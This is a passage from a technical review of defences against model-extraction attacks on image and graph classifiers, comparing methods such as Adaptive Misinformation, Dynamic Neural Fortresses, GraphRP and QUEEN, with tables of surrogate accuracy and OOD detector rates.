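*Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that gives attackers poor answers while using little computation. It attaches small classifiers, called exits, at several depths of a trained network. Engineers normally add exits to save time, since the network can stop as soon as one of them is confident. This defence trains the exits so that out-of-distribution queries leave early and familiar inputs leave late. Early layers mostly detect simple features, so the answers from early exits are poor.

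The network's first exit computes class probabilities for a query. If the highest one reaches that exit's threshold, the server returns the answer and stops. Otherwise the computation continues to the next exit. Suppose the threshold is 0.80. If the query is a cat and the first exit assigns "pug" a probability of 0.92, the server returns "pug". A Pomeranian that gets 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 at the same exit continues, and the last layers can classify it properly.

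The training has to produce this pattern of confidence. It uses the entropy of an answer, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is low for confident answers and high for even ones. With three classes, an answer of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.15, and an even answer has 1.10. For ID data and $N$ exits the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{id}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[I(X;Z_i)-I(Z_i;Y)+\alpha_i s_i H(p_i)\Big],\qquad s_i=\begin{cases}+1 & i=N\\ -1 & i<N,\end{cases}$$

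where $p_i$ is the answer at exit $i$, $Z_i$ is the internal representation there and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The last term makes the final exit confident about dogs and the earlier ones unsure. The first two favour representations that keep what matters for the breed and drop other details of the picture. Mutual information is too hard to compute directly, so the actual training uses an approximation.

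For outliers, Luan and colleagues reverse every sign in the training loss. This makes the early exits confident about cats and the final exit unsure, while the representations keep irrelevant detail and lose their connection with the labels. The labels are the first exit's predictions, since no breed label is correct for a cat. The early exits thus learn to be confident while moving away from the label the network first gave.

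Adaptive Misinformation applies the usual confidence test, treating low confidence at the end of the network as a sign of an OOD query. This defence instead lets a query exit when confidence is high near the beginning. The sorting is far from perfect. In one test, 55 per cent of the attacker's queries left at the first exit, and the rest went deeper, where the answers are more informative.

Luan and colleagues also tested MeCo, a 2023 defence that they class as defensive training. Its effectiveness depended heavily on the images the attacker used. When a data-free attack generated its own images, MeCo protected a CIFAR-10 target about as well as Dynamic Neural Fortresses. When the attacker sent real photographs of objects to a bird classifier, MeCo lowered surrogate accuracy only from 55 to 51 per cent, while Dynamic Neural Fortresses lowered it to 15 per cent. Both kinds of query are OOD,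 so a defence that works against one kind of OOD query may do little against another.

### Disturbing the layers of a finished model

*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the idea to graphs, which are nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. A graph neural network (GNN) might predict from this graph whether the molecule causes mutations. It represents each node by a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list using the lists of the node's neighbours. Noise added to one node therefore spreads to others. Wen and colleagues give this as a reason why defences designed for images damage GNNs.

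They assume that attack queries are likely to be OOD, and that the defender can train with an auxiliary OOD set different from the attacker's. Their formal definition of OOD is loose, because it requires only that in-distribution and OOD data share no exact examples. A newly collected molecule of the same type as the training molecules would meet that definition, but a defence that looks for unusual structure should let it through.

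Model reprogramming normally adapts a finished model to a new task by adding a learned change to what the model processes, with the weights left as they are. In the defence, GraphRP, the new task is to fail on unfamiliar graphs. At each layer $l$ the server adds a learned vector $\delta^{(l)}$ to every node's numbers $\mathbf{H}^{(l)}$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{H}}^{(l)}=\mathbf{H}^{(l)}+\alpha(G)\,\lambda\tanh\big(\delta^{(l)}\big).$$

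The tanh function and the constant $\lambda$ limit the size of the disturbance, and the gate $\alpha(G)$ decides how much of it a graph $G$ receives. To set the gate, the server summarises the graph's shape: how many neighbours the nodes have, how often those neighbours are connected to each other, and a few numbers (eigenvalues) that describe the overall pattern of connections. It then finds the squared distance $d_{\min}$ from this summary to the nearest of five prototypes, which are typical summaries from the training data:

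$$\alpha(G)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(d_{\min}-\tau)}}.$$

Adaptive Misinformation blends its two answers with the same kind of curve that Wen and colleagues use, but applies it to confidence instead of shape. Its curve has a steepness of 1,000, while theirs has a steepness of 10. Wen and colleagues also scale each summary to length 1, which keeps the distances small, so their defence may never completely stop disturbing answers. If the threshold $\tau$ is 0.1, a graph that matches a prototype exactly still gets 27 per cent of the disturbance, and this falls below 1 per cent only once $\tau$ exceeds 0.46. Training adjusts $\tau$, but ordinary customers probably receive some of the disturbance. The target model lost between 1.3 and 1.6 points of accuracy on three datasets and 3.0 on a fourth, although their paper puts the loss below 2 per cent.

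Training adjusts the added vectors, $\tau$ and the prototypes, but not the model's own weights. Cross-entropy on ID graphs keeps the answers to customers accurate, a third term keeps the prototypes close to the training data, and on outliers the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{out}}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\mu-\mathrm{KL}(f(x),\tilde f(x))\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the original model and $\tilde f$ the disturbed one. The loss reaches zero once the two answers differ by the margin $\mu$. So GraphRP, unlike the misinformation function, trains directly for a difference from the target's own answers on unfamiliar inputs.

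Wen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on $Q$, the amount by which a surrogate's loss on ID graphs exceeds the target's:

$$Q\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{G\sim ood}\Big[\tfrac12\,\alpha(G)^2\,\tilde\delta^{\top}\mathbf{I}(G)\,\tilde\delta\Big]-2M\cdot \mathrm{TV}(id,ood).$$

Here $\tilde\delta$ is the disturbance before gating, $\mathbf{I}(G)$ measures how strongly small disturbances change the target's output, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The first term approximates part of a loss that can't exceed $M$, so the bound drops to zero or below once TV reaches one half. The bound therefore guarantees nothing when customers' and attackers' graphs are clearly different, which is when the gate works best.

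The case for the defence therefore rests on experiments. The attacker used Knockoff Nets, with three kinds of surrogate on each of three datasets. With soft labels, surrogate accuracy was 0.6 to 15 percentage points lower under GraphRP than under Adaptive Misinformation. For example, against a target that classifies compounds by whether they cause mutations, one surrogate reached 76.5 per cent accuracy without a defence, 72.2 under Adaptive Misinformation and 60.3 under GraphRP.

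### A defence that worries about typical inputs instead

GraphRP treats distance from the prototypes as a warning sign. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, also measure distance from the centre of the data but draw the opposite conclusion. They found that a classifier trained on examples near the centre of each class did better than one trained on examples from the edges. A query near the centre should therefore give more away. They score it as

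$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{d-\bar d}{\bar d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the centre of the predicted class, $\bar d$ is a typical distance for that class and erfc is the complementary error function, which falls smoothly as its input grows. The score is 0.92 at the centre, 0.50 at the typical distance and 0.08 at twice that distance. A cat that the target places far from every breed hardly counts.

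QUEEN (query unlearning) adds up how much of each class's central region a series of queries has covered. While the total is low, the server changes its answers slightly. Above a threshold, it uses several stand-in models to estimate the attacker's current surrogate and returns probabilities that push the surrogate's training backwards. QUEEN defends against informative queries from any distribution, and an attacker who sends only distant outliers would take much longer to trigger it.

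### What the designs require

The defences that depend on OOD queries compare as follows:

| Defence | Auxiliary OOD set | How it separates queries | Added cost per query | Does a hard label still mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Misinformation | Yes | Explicitly, by confidence | About one extra pass | Yes |
| Ensemble of Diverse Models | Yes | Implicitly, through training | A small hash network | Yes |
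| Isolation and Induction | Yes | Implicitly, through training | None | Often only a little |
| Dynamic Neural Fortresses | Yes, real or generated | By confidence at trained exits | Negative, as many queries stop early | Yes, but unevenly |
| GraphRP | Yes | Explicitly, by graph structure | About 8% | Yes |

All five require choosing outliers in advance, though the choice may not have to be precise. Luan and colleagues trained their defence for a classifier of 200 kinds of object using indoor scenes, house numbers or generated images as outliers. Surrogate accuracy stayed between 55.5 and 59.7 per cent, compared with 73.4 per cent without a defence. This test covered only one target and one attack, and the MeCo results are a reason for caution.

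Explicit detection is easier to adjust. If customers complain about wrong answers, a provider using Adaptive Misinformation can lower the threshold the same day, while one using the ensemble or Isolation and Induction would have to retrain the model. Implicit separation also still puts honest customers at risk. If someone sends a blurred picture of a mongrel and the ensemble's members treat it as an outlier, the hash effectively determines which breed is returned, and the provider has no record that anything unusual happened.

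The computation needed per query depends on how the provider runs the model. Kariyappa and colleagues estimate that their hash network adds about 2.5 per cent to the computation for a CIFAR-10 query, because only one member of the ensemble answers. *Isolation and Induction* found that the published code runs every member when queries arrive in batches, which would make a five-member ensemble use about five times as much computation. Placing each member on its own machine would avoid this. Luan and colleagues report that their early exits roughly double the speed. Reply times could again reveal which answers are misleading, though with early exits the misleading answers would tend to be the quick ones.

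Some of the savings require longer training. In the timings from *Isolation and Induction*, training on CIFAR-10 with Adaptive Misinformation took 3.5 times as long as training an undefended model, compared with 8.7 times for the ensemble and 12.2 times for the paper's own method. Dynamic Neural Fortresses and GraphRP leave the trained model's weights unchanged and train only small additions, so a provider could add them to a classifier already in use.

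### When the attacker sees only the top class

A distortion that leaves the top class unchanged has no effect on a hard label. The ensemble should still work well with hard labels, because its members disagree about the class itself. In Kariyappa and colleagues' tests, it lowered the accuracy of hard-label surrogates of a CIFAR-10 target from 73.6 to 55.0 per cent, about as large a drop as with soft labels. GraphRP's loss doesn't require the top class to change, but it seems to change often enough to harm hard-label surrogates, whose accuracy fell from 73.5 to 57.2 per cent for the mutation classifier.

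Dynamic Neural Fortresses gave mixed results. It cut hard-label surrogate accuracy for the bird classifier from 31.3 to 16.0 per cent, but against a data-free attack on CIFAR-10 it cut accuracy only from 84.7 to 76.5 per cent. QUEEN is designed for attackers who receive the full list of probabilities and train on it.

Isolation and Induction has the clearest weakness, as it is much less effective against hard-label attacks. On CIFAR-100, it cut surrogate accuracy from 50.9 to 9.7 per cent when the attacker used soft labels, but only from 27.4 to 22.0 per cent with hard labels. On CIFAR-10 with a different network architecture, surrogate accuracy under the defence was 15.2 per cent with soft labels and 66.4 per cent with hard labels.

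The induction loss suggests why. Suppose that, for an image of a cat, the stand-in gives three classes probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and the target gives them 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The KL divergence is 0.94. If training moves the target's probabilities to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the divergence falls to 0.0003 and a surrogate learns almost nothing from the probabilities. But the first class, Pomeranian, is still the most likely, so a hard label would be "Pomeranian" with no sign of how slight the preference is.

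An attacker can exploit this even without a hard-label interface, by discarding all but the top class from the returned probabilities before training. The 66.4 per cent is therefore a better guide to the protection in that test than the 15.2 per cent.

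## How much worse do the stolen surrogates become?

Adaptive Misinformation has lowered surrogate accuracy by between 1 and 51 percentage points against Knockoff Nets, the attack that queries with ready-made pictures from another task. The Ensemble of Diverse Models has a similar range. The results for both defences depend mostly on which pictures the attacker sends and how much accuracy loss the provider accepts for its customers.

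### The original claim

Kariyappa and Qureshi state in their abstract that Adaptive Misinformation lowers surrogate accuracy by up to 40 per cent and accuracy for ordinary users by less than 0.5 per cent. Both figures are probably percentage points, since they also give the difference between 63.6 and 14.3 per cent as 49.3 per cent. Their Knockoff Nets attacker could make up to 50,000 queries and used the target's architecture for the surrogate. For CIFAR-10 and the flower classifier, the surrogate also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which makes the attack stronger.

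The most striking result comes from the classifier of 17 kinds of flower. The surrogate reached 14.3 per cent accuracy under Adaptive Misinformation and 63.6 per cent under prediction poisoning, while random guessing would give about 6. But both figures come from a setting that cut the target's accuracy for ordinary users from 98.2 per cent to 91.1, which is roughly one extra wrong answer in every 14 honest queries. The defence therefore did not achieve the 14.3 per cent result at the promised loss of under half a point. A threshold lenient enough to keep that promise would let more attack queries through, and the surrogate would probably do better.

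The comparison between Adaptive Misinformation and prediction poisoning is fairer, because both had the same accuracy for users. Adaptive Misinformation reduced the surrogates' accuracy more on all four tasks. Prediction poisoning still left surrogates nearly 50 per cent accurate on digits and flowers, even when it distorted the answers so much that the target model was useless to customers. Deceptive perturbations hardly helped, because they leave the top class correct.

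### A second test by the same group

Kariyappa and colleagues later tested Adaptive Misinformation against their new ensemble. The attacker again used Knockoff Nets with up to 50,000 queries, and they adjusted Adaptive Misinformation so that both defences had about the same accuracy for ordinary users. Surrogate accuracy was as follows:

| Target's task | Attacker's pictures | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Ensemble |
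|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing | 90.2% | 83.5% | 51.3% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits | 34.8% | 27.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.4% | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 53.0% | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| 17 kinds of flower (Flowers-17) | Indoor scenes | 69.9% | 27.2% | 30.2% |

Adaptive Misinformation lowered the flower surrogate's accuracy by nearly 43 points, but the other surrogates' accuracy by only 2 to 8. The ensemble lowered surrogate accuracy more on every task except flowers, and it reduced the target's own accuracy by less than half a point.

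Most of the ensemble's protection comes from training its members to disagree. When Kariyappa and colleagues used five ordinary models instead, the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 84.3 per cent accuracy and the digit surrogate 88.0 per cent, almost as high as with no defence. Flowers were again the exception, with five ordinary models cutting the surrogate's accuracy to 54.8 per cent.

They also doubled the query budget to 100,000, which made little difference. This is weak evidence that the ensemble can withstand a larger attack, because the attackers ran out of images. The largest query set had 70,000, and the attacker who used indoor scenes to copy the flower model had only 15,620, well short of even the original limit of 50,000. A larger surrogate network didn't help the attacker much. On CIFAR-10 it reached 67.5 per cent against the ensemble, compared with 68.5 per cent for the usual surrogate.

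### Why the results vary so much

The group's two sets of tests are hard to compare. In the original tests, the attacker sent letters to the digit classifier and ImageNet pictures to the flower classifier; in the later ones, it sent clothing and indoor scenes instead. The networks also changed, and the CIFAR-10 surrogate no longer started from pretrained weights. Such differences are common, and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, argues that the field lacks established practices for evaluating these attacks.

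*Isolation and Induction* tested the same defences with a budget of 50,000 queries and 18-layer networks. Its surrogate accuracies help to separate the causes:

| Target's task | Attacker's pictures | No defence | Prediction poisoning | Adaptive Misinformation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Clothing | Handwritten letters and digits | 71.6% | 68.8% | 20.8% | 21.4% |
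| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | 70.3% | 75.3% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 50.9% | 37.4% | 24.1% | 43.8% |

The ensemble left the digit surrogate at 51.3 per cent in the 2021 test and 98.9 per cent in this one. The two tests used different networks, but the difference in queries is the more likely reason for the gap. Letters are out-of-distribution (OOD) by definition, but an O looks like a 0, an I like a 1 and an S like a 5. A digit classifier can therefore give sensible answers to many letters, and the members of an ensemble will tend to agree on them. They are much less likely to agree on pictures of shoes and shirts.

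The attacker's choice of images also limits how much accuracy a defence can remove. When the attacker sent digits to the clothing classifier, the surrogate reached only 34.8 per cent accuracy even without a defence. With the larger mixture of letters and digits, it reached 71.6 per cent without a defence, and Adaptive Misinformation lowered that by 51 points.

In both tests on CIFAR-100, the attacker sent the same kind of pictures and the undefended surrogates were about equally good. Under Adaptive Misinformation, however, the surrogate reached 51 per cent accuracy in the 2021 test and 24.1 per cent in the test by *Isolation and Induction*. Different detection thresholds probably explain much of this gap. In the test by *Isolation and Induction*, the defence lowered the target's accuracy for ordinary users by 1.63 points. In the 2021 test, the surrogate had 0.67 times its target's accuracy,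 which puts the target at about 76 per cent, no lower than the undefended model. Because the task is so difficult, a detector that left accuracy unchanged for ordinary users probably flagged very few queries.

The results are most consistent on CIFAR-10. Adaptive Misinformation lowered surrogate accuracy by 8 points in the 2021 test and 4 in the later one, and the ensemble lowered it by 17 and 7 points respectively. Here prediction poisoning did better than either, with practically the same accuracy for ordinary users, which contradicts the ranking in Kariyappa and Qureshi's paper.

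The flower result is harder to explain. *D-ADD* measured how well the MSP separates genuine queries from attack queries on the same five pairs of datasets as the 2021 test. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of attack queries, the MSP also flagged 5 per cent of genuine digits and 51 per cent of genuine flowers. Going by these rates, Adaptive Misinformation should have protected the digit classifier far better than the flower classifier, but it protected the flower classifier better.

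One possible reason is the choice of outliers. Kariyappa and Qureshi originally trained the flower classifier with indoor scenes as outliers, and the attacker in the 2021 paper also sent indoor scenes. That paper lists the outliers for the ensemble but not for Adaptive Misinformation. If Adaptive Misinformation used the same outliers as before, the target had trained on the attacker's dataset, and the 43-point fall is weak evidence of how the defence handles unfamiliar queries.

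Digits are also unusually easy to learn, as Lee and colleagues' surrogate trained on 300 images showed. If a detector misses 5 per cent of 50,000 queries, the attacker still gets 2,500 true answers. These are likely to be for the pictures that the target rates as most like digits.

### How much the false labels contribute

The Adaptive Misinformation paper separates the effect of the false labels from that of outlier exposure with an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes.

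When the target clothing classifier gave no false answers, the surrogate reached 65.87 per cent accuracy if the target had ordinary training and 39.47 per cent if it had outlier exposure. Outlier exposure alone therefore removed 26.4 points. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent, so false labels could remove at most about another 29 points.

The 2021 test measured the fall from a target with ordinary training, so its result for Adaptive Misinformation includes the effect of outlier exposure. The results in *Isolation and Induction* seem to include it too. Perhaps half of the 51-point fall in that paper's clothing test came from outlier exposure, although the networks were different, so the share could also differ. A provider wanting a simpler defence could get a good part of the benefit on this task from outlier exposure alone, without running a second model.

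On other tasks, outlier exposure may contribute much less. The induction loss in *Isolation and Induction*, which probably has a similar effect, hardly protected CIFAR-10 when used alone.

For the digit classifier, the designers also tried mixing false answers into every reply, not just replies to suspicious queries. Accuracy for customers fell steeply, while the surrogate stayed accurate. That version also lacked outlier exposure, so the difference between the two versions isn't due only to the detector.

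### Attackers who start with a few real images

Jacobian-based augmentation, which starts from a few real examples and alters them repeatedly, is a harder case for these defences. In the tests in *Isolation and Induction*, the attacker had 150 seed images and six rounds of augmentation. Adaptive Misinformation lowered the clothing surrogate's accuracy only from 71.1 to 67.7 per cent and the CIFAR-10 surrogate's from 26.2 to 24.3 per cent. The digit surrogate's accuracy rose from 73.0 to 81.2 per cent, though this may just reflect differences between training runs.

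Kariyappa and colleagues had similar results with their ensemble. It lowered the digit surrogate's accuracy from 88.5 to 79.0 per cent, but the clothing surrogate's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. It made no difference on CIFAR-10.

Both papers explain this by noting that the altered images are made from real ones and stay close to them, so the target treats many of them as in-distribution. This is hard to reconcile with the low MSP that Kariyappa and Qureshi's CIFAR-10 classifier gave such images. The weakness matters mostly for simple tasks, because the attack works badly on complicated ones. On CIFAR-100, the surrogates stayed below 5 per cent with or without a defence.

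### Attackers who generate their images

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guardian*, tested the defences against seven data-free attacks, in which a generator produces the queries. The attacker had 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet targets and 10 million for CIFAR-100. Each result is an average of five runs.

On CIFAR-10, Adaptive Misinformation lowered surrogate accuracy by 2.6 to 7.3 points, depending on the attack. The ensemble lowered it by about the same amount, and Isolation and Induction by slightly more, 4.1 to 10.5 points. The strongest attack, DisGUIDE, produced a surrogate with 94.0 per cent accuracy without a defence and 88.2 per cent under Adaptive Misinformation. The target model's accuracy was 95.5 per cent.

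Adaptive Misinformation reduced the accuracy of the predictions customers received by 0.9 points for the CIFAR-10 target, 2.0 for the CIFAR-100 target and 2.3 for the ImageNet target. Against four of the seven attacks on the ImageNet target, customers lost more accuracy than the surrogate did. On CIFAR-10, prediction poisoning gave better protection than Adaptive Misinformation against all seven attacks, while reducing the target's accuracy by 0.4 points.

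The large query budget is one reason for the poor results. Even if a detector caught 90 per cent of the queries, an attacker with 20 million would still receive 2 million true answers. Some of the generators may also have learned to produce images that get past the detector.

Another of Yang and colleagues' experiments suggests that the detector missed many of the queries. They added 0.5 to every class probability in the server's answers and rescaled the results to sum to one, which turns an answer of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 into 0.56, 0.23 and 0.21. This lowered the score of the surrogate from DFME, one of the attacks, from 88.1 to 53.5 per cent. Adaptive Misinformation makes much larger changes to the answers it alters, but the same surrogate still scored 82.0 per cent against it. If it had altered most of the answers, the surrogate should have done much worse.

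Yang and colleagues' full defence left CIFAR-10 surrogates with 10.6 to 14.9 per cent accuracy. But it works differently, by checking queries for traces of image generation and cutting off a customer if more than half of their first 50,000 look suspicious. An attacker who needs 20 million queries is therefore unlikely to get far. Yang and colleagues' paper and *Isolation and Induction* each test older defences to promote a new one, so neither team had much reason to find the best settings for Adaptive Misinformation.

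### When the surrogate learns from hard labels

Kariyappa and Qureshi also tested attackers who received probabilities but kept only the top class. Against Adaptive Misinformation, discarding the probabilities made the Knockoff Nets surrogates worse. With Jacobian-based augmentation, it sometimes helped the attacker, depending on the threshold. Adaptive Misinformation was then only equal to prediction poisoning or slightly better.

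The ensemble also protects against hard-label attacks on datasets other than CIFAR-10. Kariyappa and colleagues report that it lowered the accuracy of Knockoff Nets surrogates from 61.2 to 41.3 per cent on digits, from 28.6 to 15.6 on clothing, from 28.5 to 24.7 on CIFAR-100 and from 56.3 to 28.7 on flowers. On none of these datasets did training on hard labels produce a noticeably better surrogate than training on the ensemble's soft labels.

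In *Isolation and Induction*, Adaptive Misinformation with hard labels lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 58.0 to 14.2 per cent on clothing, from 27.4 to 16.0 on CIFAR-100 and from 69.6 to 63.1 on CIFAR-10. These results contradict *D-ADD*, which lists the defence as inapplicable to hard labels.

Data-free attacks with hard labels are much harder to stop. *MISLEADER* compares defences against DFME, which uses soft labels, and DFMS-HL, which uses hard labels and starts with a generator trained on images from unrelated classes. The comparison leaves out Adaptive Misinformation and the Ensemble of Diverse Models. It includes three defences that distort the probabilities: random noise, prediction poisoning and the gradient redirection of Mazeika and colleagues. Another, ACT, fine-tunes the target so that its output changes more on OOD inputs. The table gives the accuracy of surrogates with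 an 18-layer network:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, soft labels | CIFAR-10, hard labels | CIFAR-100, soft labels | CIFAR-100, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 84.7% | 58.7% | 72.6% |
| Random noise | 84.3% | 84.0% | 41.7% | 72.4% |
| Prediction poisoning | 78.1% | 84.1% | 38.7% | 71.8% |
| Gradient redirection | 79.3% | 84.3% | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| MeCo | 51.7% | 76.9% | 29.6% | 59.3% |
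| ACT | 46.6% | 73.9% | 24.0% | 55.4% |
| Dynamic Neural Fortresses | 53.9% | 76.5% | 18.0% | 53.0% |
| MISLEADER | 40.7% | 71.0% | 15.3% | 55.8% |

When the attack on CIFAR-10 used only hard labels, the three defences that distort probabilities had almost no effect on the surrogate's accuracy. ACT, the best of the older defences, lowered it by 11 points, compared with 41 against the soft-label attack. MISLEADER lowered it by 14 points, compared with 47.

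The hard-label attack also used fewer queries, 8 million instead of 20 million on CIFAR-10 and 10 million instead of 200 million on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 it produced the better surrogate even without a defence. An attacker can use it even on a service that returns probabilities, so the hard-label columns are the better guide for a provider worried about data-free attacks. In those columns, no defence brought a CIFAR-10 surrogate below 71 per cent.

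*MISLEADER* also reports a test against Knockoff Nets, in which its surrogates reached 40.4 per cent on digits, 54.9 on CIFAR-10 and 28.8 on CIFAR-100, all lower than those for the Ensemble of Diverse Models. But the paper's figures for that ensemble and for the undefended targets are identical to the 2021 results. It seems to have compared its new surrogates with old ones, probably trained with different networks, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

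## How well do detectors separate attack queries from ordinary ones?

Adaptive Misinformation relies on its detector both to protect the target and to avoid misleading customers by mistake. Atli and colleagues measured detection and false-alarm rates for a Knockoff Nets attack. The results range from nearly perfect to useless, depending mostly on how general the target's task is.

### Four detectors on five targets

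Atli and colleagues built five targets by fine-tuning a 34-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker sent each target either 10,000 images from ImageNet or 20,000 from OpenImages, another large photo collection. Each target's test images represented ordinary queries.

The detector that they propose is a binary classifier placed in front of the target as a filter. It uses a 101-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, with its weights frozen and its last layer replaced by logistic regression. The new layer learns to separate the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet pictures. They compared this filter with three detectors that don't train on outliers:

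- The MSP detector flags an input when the target's top probability is low.
- ODIN also uses the top probability, but first flattens the softmax and changes the input slightly to raise that probability. The change tends to have more effect on familiar inputs.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input lies from the nearest class in the target's internal features.

If $e(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together, the Mahalanobis distance (squared) is

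$$\min_c\,\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

These three detectors need a threshold. The last three columns of the table give their detection rates with thresholds that flag 5 per cent of ordinary queries. All the figures are for ImageNet queries.

| Target's task | Binary classifier, detection | Binary classifier, false alarms | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
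| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% | 77% | 94% | 89% |
| Retina scans | 99% | 1% | 5% | 49% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% | 33% | 60% | 91% |
| 200 bird species | 93% | 7% | 39% | 43% | 12% |
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech-256) | 63% | 44% | 13% | 11% | 5% |

Pretrained features made the binary classifier much more useful. On birds, a 34-layer detector trained from scratch caught 94 per cent of attack queries but flagged 20 per cent of ordinary ones, whereas the frozen pretrained network flagged only 7 per cent of ordinary queries. Training that network's last layer takes only minutes on an ordinary processor. But every query must pass through the detector's 101 layers before it reaches a 34-layer target, so the detector probably needs more computation than the model it protects.

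The MSP did worst on retina scans, where it was no better than chance, since a detector that flagged 5 per cent of all queries at random would also catch 5 per cent of attacks. This fits the overconfidence that Orekondy and colleagues found in their eye-disease classifier. Adaptive Misinformation also relies on the MSP, but with outlier exposure, which Atli and colleagues' targets didn't have. Its detection rates should therefore be better than those in the MSP column, though the table doesn't show by how much.

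The Mahalanobis detector was excellent on retina scans but poor on birds, possibly because a bird classifier's features capture small differences in plumage and are of little use for telling birds from other animals. The detector with the best average may not suit a provider's target, so the provider needs examples of attack queries to find out which one does.

### Why specific tasks are easier than general ones

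Atli and colleagues attribute the spread to the overlap between the target's classes and the attacker's pictures. ImageNet has no retina scans or traffic signs, so a detector protecting a model that classifies either only has to separate them from pictures of other things, such as sofas. But 42 per cent of the classes in Caltech-256 also occur in ImageNet. A picture from one of those classes shows something the target has learned to recognise, and a customer might have sent the same picture.

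The detector's training may have made Caltech queries look even harder to separate from attack queries. Its in-distribution (ID) examples excluded every target image whose class also occurs in ImageNet. If both collections contain backpacks, for example, the detector saw backpacks only as outliers and would tend to flag a customer's image of one. The exclusion affected 42 per cent of classes, which is close to the false-alarm rate of 44 per cent. A breakdown of the false alarms by class would show whether this is the cause.

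On Caltech, when both detectors wrongly flagged 44 per cent of ordinary queries, the MSP caught 87 per cent of attack queries and the filter caught 63 per cent. But no provider could give misleading labels to 44 per cent of its customers' queries. When the MSP wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of ordinary queries, it caught 13 per cent of attack queries, so an attacker who sent 50,000 queries would still get true answers to 43,500 of them.

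Detection would help most where the task is narrow but easy to copy. The traffic-sign surrogate was nearly as accurate as its target, and the filter could have caught nearly all of the queries used to train it. The Caltech surrogate reached 0.97 times its target's accuracy, but the detectors offer very little protection in that case. The retina-scan model is easy to protect, but its surrogate reached only 0.75 times its accuracy even without a defence.

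### How many flagged queries are attacks?

Even a detector with a high detection rate can flag mostly innocent queries, because attacks are rare. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of all queries that come from attackers, the share of flagged queries that are attacks is

$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose that $\pi$ is 1 per cent, as it would be if an attacker's 50,000 queries arrived among 5 million in total. Out of every 10,000 queries, 100 are attacks and 9,900 are ordinary. With the rates measured by Atli and colleagues, the detectors would flag the following:

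| Target and detector | Attacks flagged | Ordinary queries flagged | Attacks as a share of flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, binary classifier | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| Birds, binary classifier | 93 | 693 | 12% |
| Caltech-256, MSP at 5% false alarms | 13 | 495 | 2.6% |
| Caltech-256, binary classifier | 63 | 4,356 | 1.4% |

The bird filter scores 93 per cent on both measures, but about seven customer queries get misinformation for every attack query that does. On Caltech-256, a query flagged by the binary classifier is hardly more likely to be an attack than one picked at random.

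These shares change with the amount of attack traffic. When nobody is attacking, every flagged query is ordinary. If a data-free attacker sent 20 million queries to a service that received 5 million ordinary ones, 98 per cent of the queries flagged by the bird filter would be attacks. But the filter would still flag 7 per cent of customers' queries.

Rare attacks are a problem for any alarm system. Usually a person can investigate an alarm before acting on it, but Adaptive Misinformation gives a false answer immediately. Providers therefore need a low false-alarm rate, but lowering it means detecting fewer attacks. On birds, changing the MSP threshold reduced false alarms from 7 to 5 per cent but also reduced detection from 48 to 39 per cent. Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is high for a defence that is supposed to reduce customers' accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

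### Near and far from the training data

Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection covers much more than model stealing, and its benchmarks can show whether the results of Atli and colleagues are typical. *OpenOOD* (2022) introduced a common set of tests that distinguish near-OOD from far-OOD inputs. Near-OOD inputs belong to new classes but otherwise look like the training data, as CIFAR-100 pictures do for a model trained on CIFAR-10. Far-OOD inputs, such as handwritten digits and textures for the same model, also differ in style or subject.

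Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested about 40 methods on larger datasets. They scored each by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random ID one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The table shows the results for a classifier with ordinary training that uses the MSP, and for one trained with outlier exposure:

| Target's training data | MSP, near | MSP, far | Outlier exposure, near | Outlier exposure, far |
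|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.7% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 77.8% | 88.3% | 81.4% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 83.3% | 90.1% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 76.0% | 85.2% | not tested | not tested |

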